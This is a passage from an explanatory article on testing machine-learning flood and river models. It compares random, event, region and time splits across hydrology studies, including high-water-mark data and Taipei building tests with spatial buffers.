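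A combined split withholds storms and places together, which leaves a lot of data unused. With ten storms simulated in each of ten cities, withholding two storms and two cities leaves 64 floods for training and 4 for testing. The other 32 share either a storm or a city with the test set, so the developers have to discard them.

River models are usually less accurate when tested on unseen places than on unseen periods. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports a worldwide median NSE of 0.60 for an LSTM tested on later years at rivers in its training data, and 0.43 at rivers withheld from training. The share of rivers with an NSE below zero was 9% in the first test and 24% in the second.

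### Training on dry years and testing on wet ones

Hydrologists had a stricter scheme long before they used neural networks. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the difficulty of the test should match that of the task. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, describe his four levels:

| Test | Training and test data |
|---|---|
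| Split-sample | Two periods on the same river |
| Proxy-basin | Two neighbouring rivers |
| Differential split-sample | Contrasting periods on the same river, such as dry and wet years |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Contrasting periods on neighbouring rivers |

Klemeš considered passing such a test necessary but not sufficient for using a model. Nicolle and colleagues add that past dry and wet periods may differ from each other far less than past and future climates do.

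Some recent river studies split their data so that the training and test years are similar. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) ranks the years by total flow, then puts the wettest and driest in the training set and the next most extreme pair in the test set. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) does the same. This split is reasonable for comparing model designs, but no test year is wetter or drier than every training year, so the scores don't measure how well the models extrapolate to wetter or drier years.

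Reporting scores separately for dry and wet test years is also weaker than Klemeš's test, because the model has trained on both kinds of year. In *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains models on data up to 2010 and tests them on 2011–2022, every model did worse in dry years. A transformer had the largest gap, with an NSE of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones. *EvoBench* interprets this as poor generalisation across climates, but part of the gap may come from how NSE is calculated. Flow usually varies less in dry years, so the same error gives a lower NSE.

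Nicolle and colleagues offer a test that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. It calculates the bias in each year's flow over a simulation of at least 20 years and checks whether the bias changes with that year's temperature or rainfall. If a model's flows are 5% too high in dry years and 5% too low in wet ones, it will probably underestimate flow in a wetter climate. The test includes the years used for calibration, on the assumption that no single year affects the model much. A large neural network can fit its training years too closely for that assumption to hold, so its developers should use predictions for years withheld from training.

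### High-water marks from 39 floods

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing*, scored the same flood-depth model on random, event and region splits. They used 5,689 high-water marks from 39 floods in 24 US states and Puerto Rico, rather than simulations. Surveyors record these marks after a flood to show how high the water reached. The team added 3,185 zero-depth samples from the same sites in dry weather, for a total of 8,874 samples. The model receives terrain, satellite data and the weather up to six hours before the flood's peak.

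| Split | Average absolute error, all samples | Average absolute error, surveyed marks only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.257 m | 0.392 m |
| Whole events withheld | 0.386 m | 0.574 m |
| Regions withheld (four versions) | 0.356–0.374 m | 0.497–0.629 m |

The right-hand column is more informative because the dry samples are easy to predict. In the random test, the model's average error on them was only 1.5 centimetres.

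On withheld events, the model's error at the marks was no lower than if it had predicted the median training depth everywhere, and R² there fell from 0.29 to 0.03. The model could still distinguish floods from dry weather, but barely distinguished deep water from shallow.

The random split looks better because surveyors often record several marks close together after one flood. Two marks 100 metres apart usually have identical weather data, and their terrain maps, each 7.65 kilometres across, overlap by almost 99%. If one mark is in the training set with a depth of 1.2 metres, the model can predict about 1.2 metres for the other without having learned how rain and terrain produce that depth. When 80% of samples are in the training set, a test mark with three such neighbours has a 99% chance of having at least one of them there.

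Neighbouring marks can also reveal errors in the terrain map, because these errors are often similar along a whole street. In the random test, subtracting the mapped ground height from the surveyed water level gave an error of 0.93 metres, and the model's error was smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that this ability to correct the terrain map didn't transfer to new events.

The event split is harder than a test on new storms alone, because most of the withheld storms struck places far from the training marks. The loss due to new storms therefore can't be separated from the loss due to new places. The region splits withhold parts of river basins and keep the other parts for training, so the same flood can appear in both the training and test data. Moving the test areas closer to the training areas didn't clearly reduce the error.

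Some of the failure may come from the model's training. More than half of the samples have a depth of exactly zero, so a squared-error loss pulls uncertain predictions towards low values. Zhou and colleagues suggest training a separate depth model on the flooded marks alone, but haven't tried it.

They also show why a transfer test needs a simple baseline. For Hurricane Florence, a withheld event, they mapped the flood at Lumberton, North Carolina, by interpolating between predicted water levels at 28 marks. Compared with a map based on the surveyed levels, this map had a CSI of 0.85, while a map that assumed a depth of 50 centimetres at every mark had a CSI of 0.86.

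### Separate tests of time and space in Taipei

In August 2026, a team published tests of flood models for 30,421 buildings in Taipei, using eight storms from 2015 to 2026. The team scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random flooded building above a random unflooded one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average AUC for predictions one hour ahead was 0.694 over seven storms.

When the team trained on storms from 2015–2019 and tested on 2022–2024, the AUC fell to 0.490, no better than guessing. For the test in space, it trained on one side of the city and tested on the other:

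| Direction | AUC without a buffer | AUC with a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| West to east | 0.980 | 0.523 |
| East to west | 0.609 | 0.574 |

Once the buffer separated the training and test blocks, buildings on either side of the boundary no longer shared terrain and drains, and almost all of the model's apparent success in transferring from west to east disappeared. A developer who withholds a district from training without a buffer could therefore get a score nearly as misleading as one from a random split.

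The test across time periods doesn't isolate the effect of climate change, because the source of the rainfall data and the quality of the flood records changed over the same years. Training on recent storms and testing on those of 2015–2019 also gave an average AUC of about 0.50. Adding simulated floods to the training data raised this average to 0.68, but made the result worse for one of the four storms. The flood records are also sparse. In one storm, only about 15 buildings counted as flooded, and buildings that nobody reported counted as dry.

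### Which uses the published tests support

| Intended use | Data to withhold together | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new storms in a known city | Whole storms | Forlì, 38 events |
| Record floods on a known river | All years with large floods | US rivers, floods above the 5-year level |
| Later years in a known place | The last years and, if possible, the wettest | US rivers and Taipei |
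| Familiar storms in a new city | A whole city | Houston, and Zurich to Lucerne and Singapore |
| New storms in a new city | Storms and cities | High-water marks, event split |
| A known coast under a higher sea | Every run at that sea level | San Francisco Bay, 1.0 to 1.5 metres |
| New rainstorms in a new city under a higher sea | Storms, cities and sea levels | None of those covered here |

Only the Forlì test strongly supports using learned models to map flood depths, and that support covers only agreement with a simulator in storms within the training range. The San Francisco test is weak evidence about performance at a higher sea level, because its wall layouts were so similar.

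Passing separate tests on two conditions doesn't show that a model will work when both occur together. Suppose a model trained in a city with large drains passes a test on heavy storms there and another on light storms in a new city with small drains. It passes the second test because the drains in both cities can carry the water from a light storm. In a heavy storm in the new city, the small drains overflow, but the model predicts dry streets. A higher sea level can cause the same failure by blocking the outlets of drains that worked in every earlier test.

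Developers could run the missing test with a simulator that includes rain, drains and the sea. They would train the model on simulated floods in several coastal cities at two or three sea levels, then have it predict flooding from heavier storms at a higher sea level in a city left out of training. The score would only measure agreement with the simulator, so they would also need surveyed depths from real floods where heavy rain coincided with a high tide.
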